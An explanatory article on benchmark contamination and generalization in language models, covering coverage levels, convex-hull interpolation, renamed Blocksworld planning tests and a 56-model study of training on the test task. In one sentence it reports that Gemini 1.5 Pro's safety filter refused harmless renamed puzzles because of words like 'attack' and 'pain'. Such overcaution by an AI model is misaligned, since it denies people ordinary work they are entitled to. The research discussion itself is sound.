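# Does web-scale training data make most AI tests in-distribution?

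## What "in-distribution" means when the training data is most of the web

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Companies train these models on trillions of words, mostly from the public web, and then test them with exam questions, programming tasks and puzzles. Machine learning researchers call a test item in-distribution if it comes from the same source of examples as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. Success on in-distribution items shows that a model has absorbed its training data well, but only out-of-distribution items can show that what it learned applies beyond that data. When the training data is most of the web, an ordinary test may not contain any out-of-distribution items, and researchers disagree about how much of the models' apparent competence is due to this.

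### How developers train and test a language model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole training set.

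Most companies don't disclose how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes its full process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need over 30,000 years to read them. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens that the team chose or made to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, including some worked reasoning. The team then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) on example responses, shows it pairs of better and worse responses, and finally has it attempt problems while software rewards answers that pass its checks. The team built a tool to remove test items from the data, but it also used a suite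 of benchmarks to guide its data decisions for the first two stages, so it chose that data with the kinds of test the model would face in mind.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. MMLU, for years the benchmark that companies quoted most, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

### The textbook setting, and where it breaks

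Suppose a bank has a million handwritten cheques and wants software to read them. Engineers shuffle the cheques, train the software on most of them and hold back the rest as a test. Because of the shuffle, the training and test cheques are independent draws from one distribution. If the software reads 80% of 1,000 held-back cheques correctly, its accuracy on all such cheques is therefore very probably within 2.5 percentage points of 80%. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use the term statistical generalization for performance that carries over to unseen data from the same distribution. This doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on cheques from another country. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls the split into training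 and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designer of a test once specified the training set too. With language models, the developer picks the training data and often keeps it private, while somebody else writes the test, so the two are not random samples from one dataset. Test writers often put their tests online, where the next crawl can pick them up. Tests that draw on Wikipedia or other public material overlap with the crawl from the day they appear. Companies may also store the questions that evaluators send to their models and train on them later. Zhang and colleagues cite a check of GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces, in which the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.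 The sample is small and the newer problems may have been harder, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless the model had seen the older problems in training.

There is also no longer a single training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an item is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular stage of training. A coding instruction in an odd format may be ordinary in the web crawl but unlike the smaller set of examples that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model then fails, it has failed at following instructions and may still have the relevant knowledge. Purpose-made data further blurs what counts as in-distribution, since developers can target a test without having its questions. *Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42,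 argues that a description of the test distribution is now enough to optimize for it.

Outsiders mostly can't check this. Of the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues examined, nine came with usable information on overlap, four through open training data and five through published statistics. Disclosure has not obviously improved since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. They had rewritten the scoring criteria in between, so the fall is not purely a change in behaviour. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. As Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, California and the European Union now require disclosure, but only of summaries of what the datasets contain.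 Outsiders can't use a summary to check whether the training data included a given question.

Researchers who want a clean out-of-distribution case therefore tend to train a model on a small dataset whose contents they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then tested it on text with typing errors. The same test would not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on most of the web, because the web contains typing errors.

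### Five levels of coverage

People often disagree about whether a test was "in the training data" because they mean different things by the phrase. Coverage is how much of what a test requires already appears in the training data, and it helps to specify the level at which we measure it. For example, a school problem might ask how many rolls are left if a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. The answer is 7 × 12 − 59 = 25.

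| Level of coverage | What the training data contains | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | The baker problem word for word, with the answer 25 | Recall it |
| Reworded item | A grocer has seven full crates, a dozen lemons in each, and gives away 59 lemons; 25 remain | Match the two stories and carry the answer over |
| Same task or format | Thousands of school word problems with one-number answers, but none that multiplies and then subtracts | Work out which operations this story calls for |
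| Same procedure | A stock-keeping script that multiplies boxes by units per box and subtracts the units shipped | Recognize that a story about rolls has the same structure |
| Component skills only | Times tables, subtraction drills, and ordinary prose in which selling things leaves a shop with fewer of them | Put the pieces together in the right order |

Coverage at one level doesn't always mean coverage at another. A training set can include the format of school word problems but not this procedure, or the reverse. A baker problem with 9 trays and 61 rolls sold covers both, but a model that had only memorized its answer would get the original wrong. Matches further down the table are also harder to detect. Software that looks for shared runs of words will find the copied baker problem but miss the lemon example, and no simple search will find the stock-keeping script.

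Whether a test counts as in-distribution can depend on the level at which it is compared with the training data. Nearly every test relies on component skills that appear somewhere on the web, so nearly every test is in-distribution at that level, but few, if any, of the exact items in a new, well-guarded test will be in the training data. Familiar content also doesn't make the whole situation familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

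### The two views

On the coverage view, models succeed mainly because their training data contains material similar to the test. A careful defender would say that models can do this by blending known solutions and filling in new details, without looking answers up. The web is enormous, and developers add data for whatever their models do badly, so almost any question a test-writer thinks of will resemble something in the training data, whether a differently worded version of the question, the same task or the same procedure. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models learn representations, states the premise most bluntly, saying that the pretraining set is so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be absent from it. If the view is right, a jump in scores may reflect new data more than new ability. Hardt compares the models to students, one of whom may simply have crammed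 harder for the exam. Performance should also fall as tests move away from anything in the training set.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a version of this view and describes what models do as approximate retrieval. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, also holds a version of it, and for years described neural networks as good only near their training data. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates local generalization, which handles anticipated variations within a fixed context, from broad and extreme generalization, which extend to whole categories of tasks and to really new situations. Chollet also argued that a demanding test should be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because they could have prepared it for any situation they anticipated.

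Defenders of the generalization view say that models learn procedures and concepts that work well beyond the material they were trained on. They can grant that coverage helps a great deal, but they argue that a model with limited capacity, which must predict trillions of varied tokens, does better to learn how subtraction works than to store every subtraction. Once learned, a procedure applies even to inputs that resemble nothing in the data. Reizinger and colleagues defend a cautious form of this view. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings that follow two rules: all the a's come before all the b's, and there are equal numbers of each. They then gave it openings such as "abaa", which break the first rule and so had zero probability in training, and checked whether it would still complete the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's.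 It did so in 43.7% of cases, compared with 0% for an untrained network.

As a control, the team used additional training to push two other models towards or away from the matching rule. Both reached the same minimal error on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently on the strange ones. So a perfect in-distribution score doesn't settle how a model behaves elsewhere, and something in the architecture or the training process determines that behavior. Still, 43.7% is well short of mastery, even though the language has only two letters.

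*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) provides a second, cleaner controlled result. It trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Each function corresponded to a direction on a sphere, and the training functions came only from a cap around one pole. With a narrow cap, the models did well only near it. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees from the pole, out of a possible 180, they did well in every direction, including those absent from training. Wide coverage produced generalization here, which is a problem for either side of the debate if it treats the two as alternatives.

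Both sides can agree that a right answer proves little when the same item was in the training data. They disagree about the bottom rows of the table, where the model has to recognize a procedure in a new setting or assemble one from parts. Some add that the two explanations can't be distinguished in these cases, even in principle.

### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" doesn't settle it

An older and seemingly more exact version of the question is whether models only interpolate or also extrapolate. Interpolation means answering a new case by blending or filling in between known ones, while extrapolation means going outside them. If models only interpolate, the coverage view looks right.

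*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the most common formal definition of interpolation isn't useful for high-dimensional data. The definition treats each example as a point in space, with one coordinate per measurement. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point is interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

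If we measure the heights of 999 people, the hull is the range from the shortest to the tallest, and a thousandth person has only a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside it. If we instead take 3,072 unrelated measurements of each person, as many as there are numbers in a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, almost every new person will fall outside the range on at least one. The chance of being inside the range on all of them is 0.998 multiplied by itself 3,072 times, or about 0.2%. The chance of being in the hull is even lower, because the hull is smaller than the box that the ranges form.

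Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. That is 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and a 148-digit number for 1,000. The researchers found the same pattern in real images when they tested random subsets of the 512 dimensions in a trained image network's internal representations. With ten dimensions, at least 90% of test images lay inside the training hull on each of three standard datasets. With thirty, the figures were 14%, 0% and 1%. Since such networks classify new images well, the researchers conclude that models extrapolate all the time and that the hull is a poor guide to how well they generalize.

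The hull definition counts near-duplicates as extrapolation, so it doesn't measure what the dispute is about, and this result doesn't support the generalization view. A copy of a training photograph with one pixel brighter than in any other picture lies outside the hull, but a system that only memorized its training data would handle it easily.

Critics can also reply that the hull was drawn in the wrong space. A house halfway along a curved road between two towns is between them for a driver, but far from the straight line joining them on a map. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the 128-dimensional activity inside small image classifiers and found that eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the training hull. Balestriero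 and colleagues had already shown that compression can make points look interpolated when they are not. When they reduced the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, to two dimensions with eight popular methods, points landed in the middle of the cloud. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed versions still classified correctly, however, which a careless compression would not achieve.

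His more useful finding was that distance to the nearest training example predicted fairly well whether the network got a test image right, and the link was stronger in the better networks. Being inside the hull was a much less reliable guide, which he could check because about half the test images lay inside when he used sixteen dimensions. Roozbeh Yousefzadeh's *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) similarly reports that every test image in the CIFAR-10 dataset lies outside the training hull, though not very far outside. A defender of the coverage view would expect this pattern, but the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and there is no agreed way to measure distance between texts. Whether the baker's rolls are close to the stock-keeping script depends on whether we compare wording or procedure, which is the question of levels again.

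The same dispute arises with geometries other than the convex hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small language model trained to infer wave-shaped functions from examples. When trained on a single wave shape, the model did worse as more of other shapes were mixed into the test functions. In a different set-up, it made almost no errors even on functions that had zero probability in training. The proposed explanation is that these functions lay in the span of the training functions, which includes anything made by adding them in any proportion, whereas a hull includes only their averages. Defenders of the generalization view can cite this as success where there was no data, while defenders of the coverage view can reply that the data contained every ingredient.

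## Renamed planning puzzles and the claim that models retrieve templates

The coverage view needs an explanation of how models can use stored material to answer questions nobody has asked before. Subbarao Kambhampati and François Chollet have each proposed one. Both explanations imply that a model should do worse on a disguised version of a familiar problem, and Kambhampati's group tested this with a block-stacking puzzle.

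### Retrieving text and retrieving programs

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, contrasts language models with databases, which return their records exactly. A language model instead rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, so the result is close to stored material but need not match any of it. He calls this approximate retrieval, and it would explain both why models produce new text and why they make things up. He compares testing them to asking the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

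Kambhampati says planning requires knowing which actions are available and what they do, and assembling them into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. He thinks retrieval can supply the knowledge but not, in general, a working sequence. A chatbot's wedding plan can look good because nobody checks whether each step will be possible when it is due.

Chollet argues that language models store small programs as well as facts. His 2023 blog post *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", so the same arithmetic served as a simple function for turning male nouns into female ones. Chollet argues that language models contain millions of much more complex functions,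 which he calls vector programs. If a prompt asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are a key that retrieves a program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. He calls the model's store of programs an interpolative database because the programs blend into one another, so a slightly different request retrieves a slightly different program.

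In Chollet's account, models can do more than recall. A program can run on a new poem, much as a template for the baker problem ("multiply, then subtract") can take any numbers. But the prompt may retrieve the wrong thing, or the program may be only roughly right. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example of each. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the trick question with equal weights is so common on the web. And a network trained on hundreds of thousands of additions gets most new sums right but keeps making errors, which Chollet takes as a sign that it blends known sums and has not learned to carry digits. He concludes that success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex.

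If either account is right, changing the names in a problem should make models perform worse, because retrieval depends on the words. A procedure that uses only the logic should be unaffected, as conventional planning software is. The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general-purpose.

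### One problem in two vocabularies

In Blocksworld, a hand has to rearrange blocks on a table, holding only one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack one, but it can only take a block that has nothing on top. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the actions and conditions. For example, you can "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and "harmony" is true in general. After the attack, all three are false and "pain" is true of the object. This is the rule for picking up a block, where "province" means that nothing is on top of the block, "planet" that it is on the table, "harmony" that the hand is empty and "pain" that the hand is holding the block.

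*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the following four-block problem in both forms. The other two blocks are on the table and are not involved.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The blue block is on the orange block | Object b craves object c |
| Goal | The orange block is on the blue block | Object c craves object b |
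| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

A third version uses random strings, so the first step begins with "wio5amhq7814n006". The prompt states all the rules in every version, so a patient reader could solve the problem without guessing that it is about blocks.

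### GPT-4 and the fall under renaming

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) generated 600 problems with three to five blocks and used software to check every plan. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the plain problems, one of the Mystery problems and none of those with random strings. With a worked example, it still solved only 26 of the Mystery problems and 12 of those with random strings. The team also gave 50 people one plain problem each, and 39 solved theirs.

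*PlanBench* (2022), which describes the test suite these problems belong to, concludes that GPT-4's successes were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning, since changing the names should not affect reasoning. GPT-4 also did not reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions, which is odd if it was working step by step, because a shorter plan has fewer steps to get wrong.

But we would also expect scores to fall under renaming if a model had learned a procedure that relies on the meaning of words. "Holding a block" implies that the block is no longer on the table, while "pain object b" gives no such hint, so the solver has to look up every consequence in the rules and keep track of it. People tend to slow down on disguised problems for the same reason. The human score of 39 out of 50 was for the plain version, so it doesn't show how much renaming would lower people's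 scores.

The disguises also add new difficulties. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer the Mystery problems because its safety filter flagged them as possibly dangerous, presumably due to words like "attack" and "pain". Random strings break up into many tokens, which the model has to copy without error. Even with the original names, GPT-4's score fell from 210 to 106 when the team wrote the problems in a formal planning notation instead of English. So GPT-4 was sensitive to presentation in general, which partly explains the renaming result.

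A better test is to tell the model what the renamed terms mean. If GPT-4 had a sound procedure for stacking blocks and only failed to see that it applied, this explanation should restore most of the 35% it scored on the original wording. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a prompt that explained every renamed term, such as "harmony" for an empty hand. GPT-4 reached 10%. This is stronger evidence than the original drop in score that GPT-4 lacks a procedure it can apply regardless of wording. The result is also a little awkward for Chollet's account, since the prompt contains the words that should retrieve a block-stacking program. He could answer that the model still had to chain three programs together (translate, solve, translate back) and that each was only approximate.

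Feedback didn't help much with the Mystery plans either. The 2023 team had a checker point out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans for up to 15 rounds, and the model repaired 41 of 50 plain plans but only 5 of 50 Mystery plans.

The clearest sign that a model is retrieving a template comes from one trained specifically for planning. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that this model solved none of the disguised Blocksworld problems, which were not in its training data. It tended to ignore the disguised rules and write ordinary Blocksworld moves. Narrow training can produce such habits, so general-purpose models may not behave the same way.

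### Reasoning models and harder problems

Over the next year, models improved on the plain problems but hardly at all on the disguised ones, as the retrieval accounts would predict. Companies then began to sell reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers and write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first to make real progress on the disguised problems. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved without a worked example. The DeepSeek-R1 scores are from *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025).

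| Model | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 582 | 256 | not reported |

The Mystery vocabulary had been public since 2022, so o1-preview might have met it in training. To rule this out, the team made new random strings for the last column, so the model's 224 correct answers there can't come from memory of the published wording. The lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorized the Mystery version, because the team also changed the prompt format.

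However, the problems were small. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, so a model's training data could in principle have included something equivalent to most of them. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways. When the team gave o1-preview 110 plain problems with six to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 steps, it solved 24%. It also correctly identified only 27 of 100 impossible problems, and for 54 of the others it wrote a full plan that could not work.

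More recent models have mostly overcome the problem of size. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; later extended to models from 2026) tested models on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write and run a planning program. Software checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. The last row shows the strongest conventional planner in the comparison, which had 30 minutes per task.

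| Solver | All 360 tasks, plain | All 360 tasks, disguised | 45 Blocksworld tasks, plain | 45 Blocksworld tasks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

After renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Both Gemini models beat the conventional planner on renamed Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its 65,536-token limit, so the limit may explain part of its drop. Meaningful names seem to help the model, but it doesn't appear to depend on them.

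Recall of particular solutions can't explain plans for hundreds of blocks, but recall of a method might. Gemini's working shows that it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This takes fewer than four actions per block and no search, so the difficulty of a plan with over a thousand steps is mainly in keeping track of the blocks. The strategy is certainly on the web, so the training data covered the procedure, though not the individual test items.

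A model might have to recognize a disguised puzzle before it can use a stored method to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working. The model regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but it never named the other four. If its success depended on recognition, the disguise should have hurt more in the domains it didn't recognize. In their results, the loss was seven tasks in both groups, from 104 solved to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. However, the rules of all eight domains had been public since 2023, and a model could draw on familiar material without naming it.

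### Kambhampati's reading of the later scores

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models are a clear advance. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors described o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. By 2025 they were more guarded about what the training does, and wrote that it was still undecided whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. The training rewards attempts that pass a check, so the model gradually learns to produce on the first try what it once reached only by guessing and checking. They describe this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

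This reading explains why progress came first in planning, mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It also fits Kambhampati's 2024 argument that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into a memory task and doesn't show that the model can plan. But if everything a model learns from practice counts as retrieval, no score on any planning test could refute the account, and a person who has practised long division until it is automatic is retrieving too. Researchers can still test how far the compiled skill reaches. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that models trained on problems of one size tend to fail on larger ones, so their account predicts that success should fade beyond the sizes used in practice. Gemini's results on hundreds of blocks are evidence against this if its practice problems were much smaller, but Google hasn't published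 what they were.

He also rejects the written working as evidence of reasoning. His group trained small models to imitate the logs of a search algorithm. Even when the models' final answers were right, many of their logs contained steps that the algorithm would not allow. This happened even on test problems from the same distribution as the training problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026) described a study in which removing half of a model's working barely affected its performance. If working is such a poor guide, Gemini's failure to name a domain is weak evidence of whether it drew on examples from that domain, though the scores don't depend on how anyone reads the working.

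The newer models may also have practised on disguised puzzles. A developer could easily arrange this with a short program that generates puzzles with fresh names and a checker that marks the answers. Disguised Blocksworld would then be in-distribution at the level of the task. But the model would still not have seen each new set of random strings, so practice could only help by teaching it to read unfamiliar rules and chain them together, a procedure that doesn't depend on names. The later scores therefore refute the claim that language models can plan only when they can use familiar words to retrieve a familiar solution. They don't show whether a model learned this procedure from general training or from thousands of puzzles of the same kind. To find out, researchers would need to control what each model practised before the test.

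## Fifty-six models given the same practice before the test

Outsiders can give every model in a comparison so much extra practice that earlier differences in practice stop mattering, even though they can't undo what a model practiced during training and usually don't know what it was. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Newer models had seemed much better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute, but most of that lead disappeared after equal practice.

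### Practising for a test without seeing it

Training on the test task means choosing or shaping training data based on knowledge of the kind of test, without using the test's own items. Unlike a leak of test items, it is often deliberate, and it makes models more useful. For example, people want chatbots to answer questions, so it makes sense to train them on questions and answers. This training covers the task or format, and sometimes the procedure, rather than the specific items that a leak would cover.

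The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data (requests paired with suitable responses) into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote part of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Less visibly, Google and Meta let benchmark scores guide their choice of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3, as the Olmo 3 team later did. This counts as practice even if nobody adds quiz questions, because a mix that happens to contain more quiz-like pages will tend to score higher and be chosen.

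*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a more direct method. Software measures how similar each document in a sample of 10 million is to a set of benchmark examples, and a classifier trained on those scores ranks the whole pool. Even the top-ranked documents were moderately similar to the benchmark examples, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A search for copied questions would therefore not reveal this kind of preparation.

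### Measuring the lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school word problems much like the one about the baker. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and all were base models, which developers had trained only to predict text and had not yet tuned to follow instructions.

Bigger models trained on more text usually score higher, so the researchers compared models at equal pretraining compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) and Llama 2 70B (70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens) used nearly the same amount.

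They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports start to mention the practices above in late 2023. Then they fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The model's accuracy on the benchmark |
| C | Its pretraining compute |
| c_e | The point, on the same logarithmic scale, where scores start to rise above chance |
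| α | How fast accuracy rises with log C after that point |
| N | 1 for a model trained after November 2023, 0 for an older one |
| θ | The average lead of newer models at equal compute |
| r | The accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions |
| ε | Random variation that the equation doesn't explain |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that scores start to rise from 25% at 10²² operations and gain 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The equation predicts 45% for an older model with 10²³ operations and 45% plus θ for a newer one. The real estimates of θ were 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The GSM8K lead is large for models with the same compute, many of them less than a year apart.

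The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they combined two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 mathematics problems and 200 million tokens. Each model went through its practice data three times. This was far less data than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but many of the older models, which had been scoring at the level of random guessing, gained ten points or more, while the newer ones gained little. After practice, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant on either.

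The researchers got similar results with cut-off dates in September 2023 and January 2024, and also when they ignored dates and compared models trained mostly on English with models trained on English and Chinese. Thirty-six instruction-tuned and chat models showed the same pattern.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model, which might have lowered the newer models' scores. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B, got worse at the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), so the team had to use a smaller one. To check whether this had biased the comparison, they searched for the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models at their original settings. The gap between the two groups was still only half a point. The GSM8K estimate is less precise. A related analysis in the same paper put the remaining difference there at zero, with a standard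 error of 3.2 points, so the real difference could be up to about six points in either direction.

### Practice with a format or memorized answers?

If practice caused the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce the same lead. The team fine-tuned a copy of each older model above a minimum size. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than those between newer and older models, which makes sense if some newer models had not practised. When the team fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

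A classifier trained to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and score was right 74% of the time on GSM8K. After the older models were given practice, it was right only 53% of the time, close to chance.

This shows that practice is enough to create a gap of the right size, but leaked answers might have had a similar effect, so practice may not have caused the actual gap. The second check addresses this uncertainty using the difference between two ways of asking a question.

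In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question, and software checks which possible answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. For the baker problem, it would compare the probabilities of "25", "35" and so on. In a multiple-choice evaluation, the prompt lists the possible answers next to letters, and the model has to pick a letter. This is a separate skill from solving the problem, and small models are often bad at it, with a strong tendency to pick A.

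Testers normally use the cloze format for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In that format, newer models had no significant lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the same models the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

Memorized answers can't easily explain this. A model that had seen a question together with its answer should give that answer a high probability whether or not it has a letter next to it, so its advantage should appear in both formats. The newer models may have memorized lettered versions in particular. But the leads also disappeared after all models practised on the multiple-choice questions collected for MMLU, which is hard to explain if the older models were behind because they hadn't seen leaked answers.

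In the reverse experiment, the team gave MMLU in the cloze format, and the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points, which was no longer significant. So newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at choosing the letter of the right answer, not because they had learned much more about law or medicine than older models with the same compute.

The team also tried five harder benchmarks. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MuSR and BBH test reasoning, MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and MATH Level 5 has difficult mathematics problems. The models practised on the same data as before.

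| Benchmark | Lead of newer models before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Newer models' leads were all significant before practice, but afterwards only those on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 were. GPQA's creators restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks, yet newer models led on it and lost that lead after practice. Keeping questions secret doesn't stop developers from preparing models for that kind of question.

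The last two rows could mean that newer models really were better at harder material, or that the practice questions didn't match the test. The second explanation accounts for at least part of the MMLU Pro result. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had hardly practised choosing E, F or G. When the team cut MMLU Pro down to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and not significant. They suspect a similar mismatch for MATH Level 5, whose questions contain far more formatted equations than the practice problems, but they didn't test this.

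### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if models score near chance until they reach a certain scale and then improve sharply. Emergence is one reason to think larger models might acquire abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models and tested them at several points along the way. Before practice, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, close to the compute used for the much smaller Pythia 410M. Practice also turned the sudden jump in scores into a fairly steady climb. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after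 it.

A likely reason is that the small models had learned some of the answers but couldn't give them in a multiple-choice format. A model that always picks A scores 25%, however much biology was in its training data. The practice questions were largely reading comprehension, so they could hardly have taught the older models MMLU's 57 subjects. The knowledge behind the higher scores must mostly have come from pretraining. This is less clear for GSM8K. After 320,000 practice problems, the starting point had fallen about 17-fold, but the straight line still explained only 86% of the variation. Those problems may also have taught the models some of the mathematics, instead of only revealing ability they already had.

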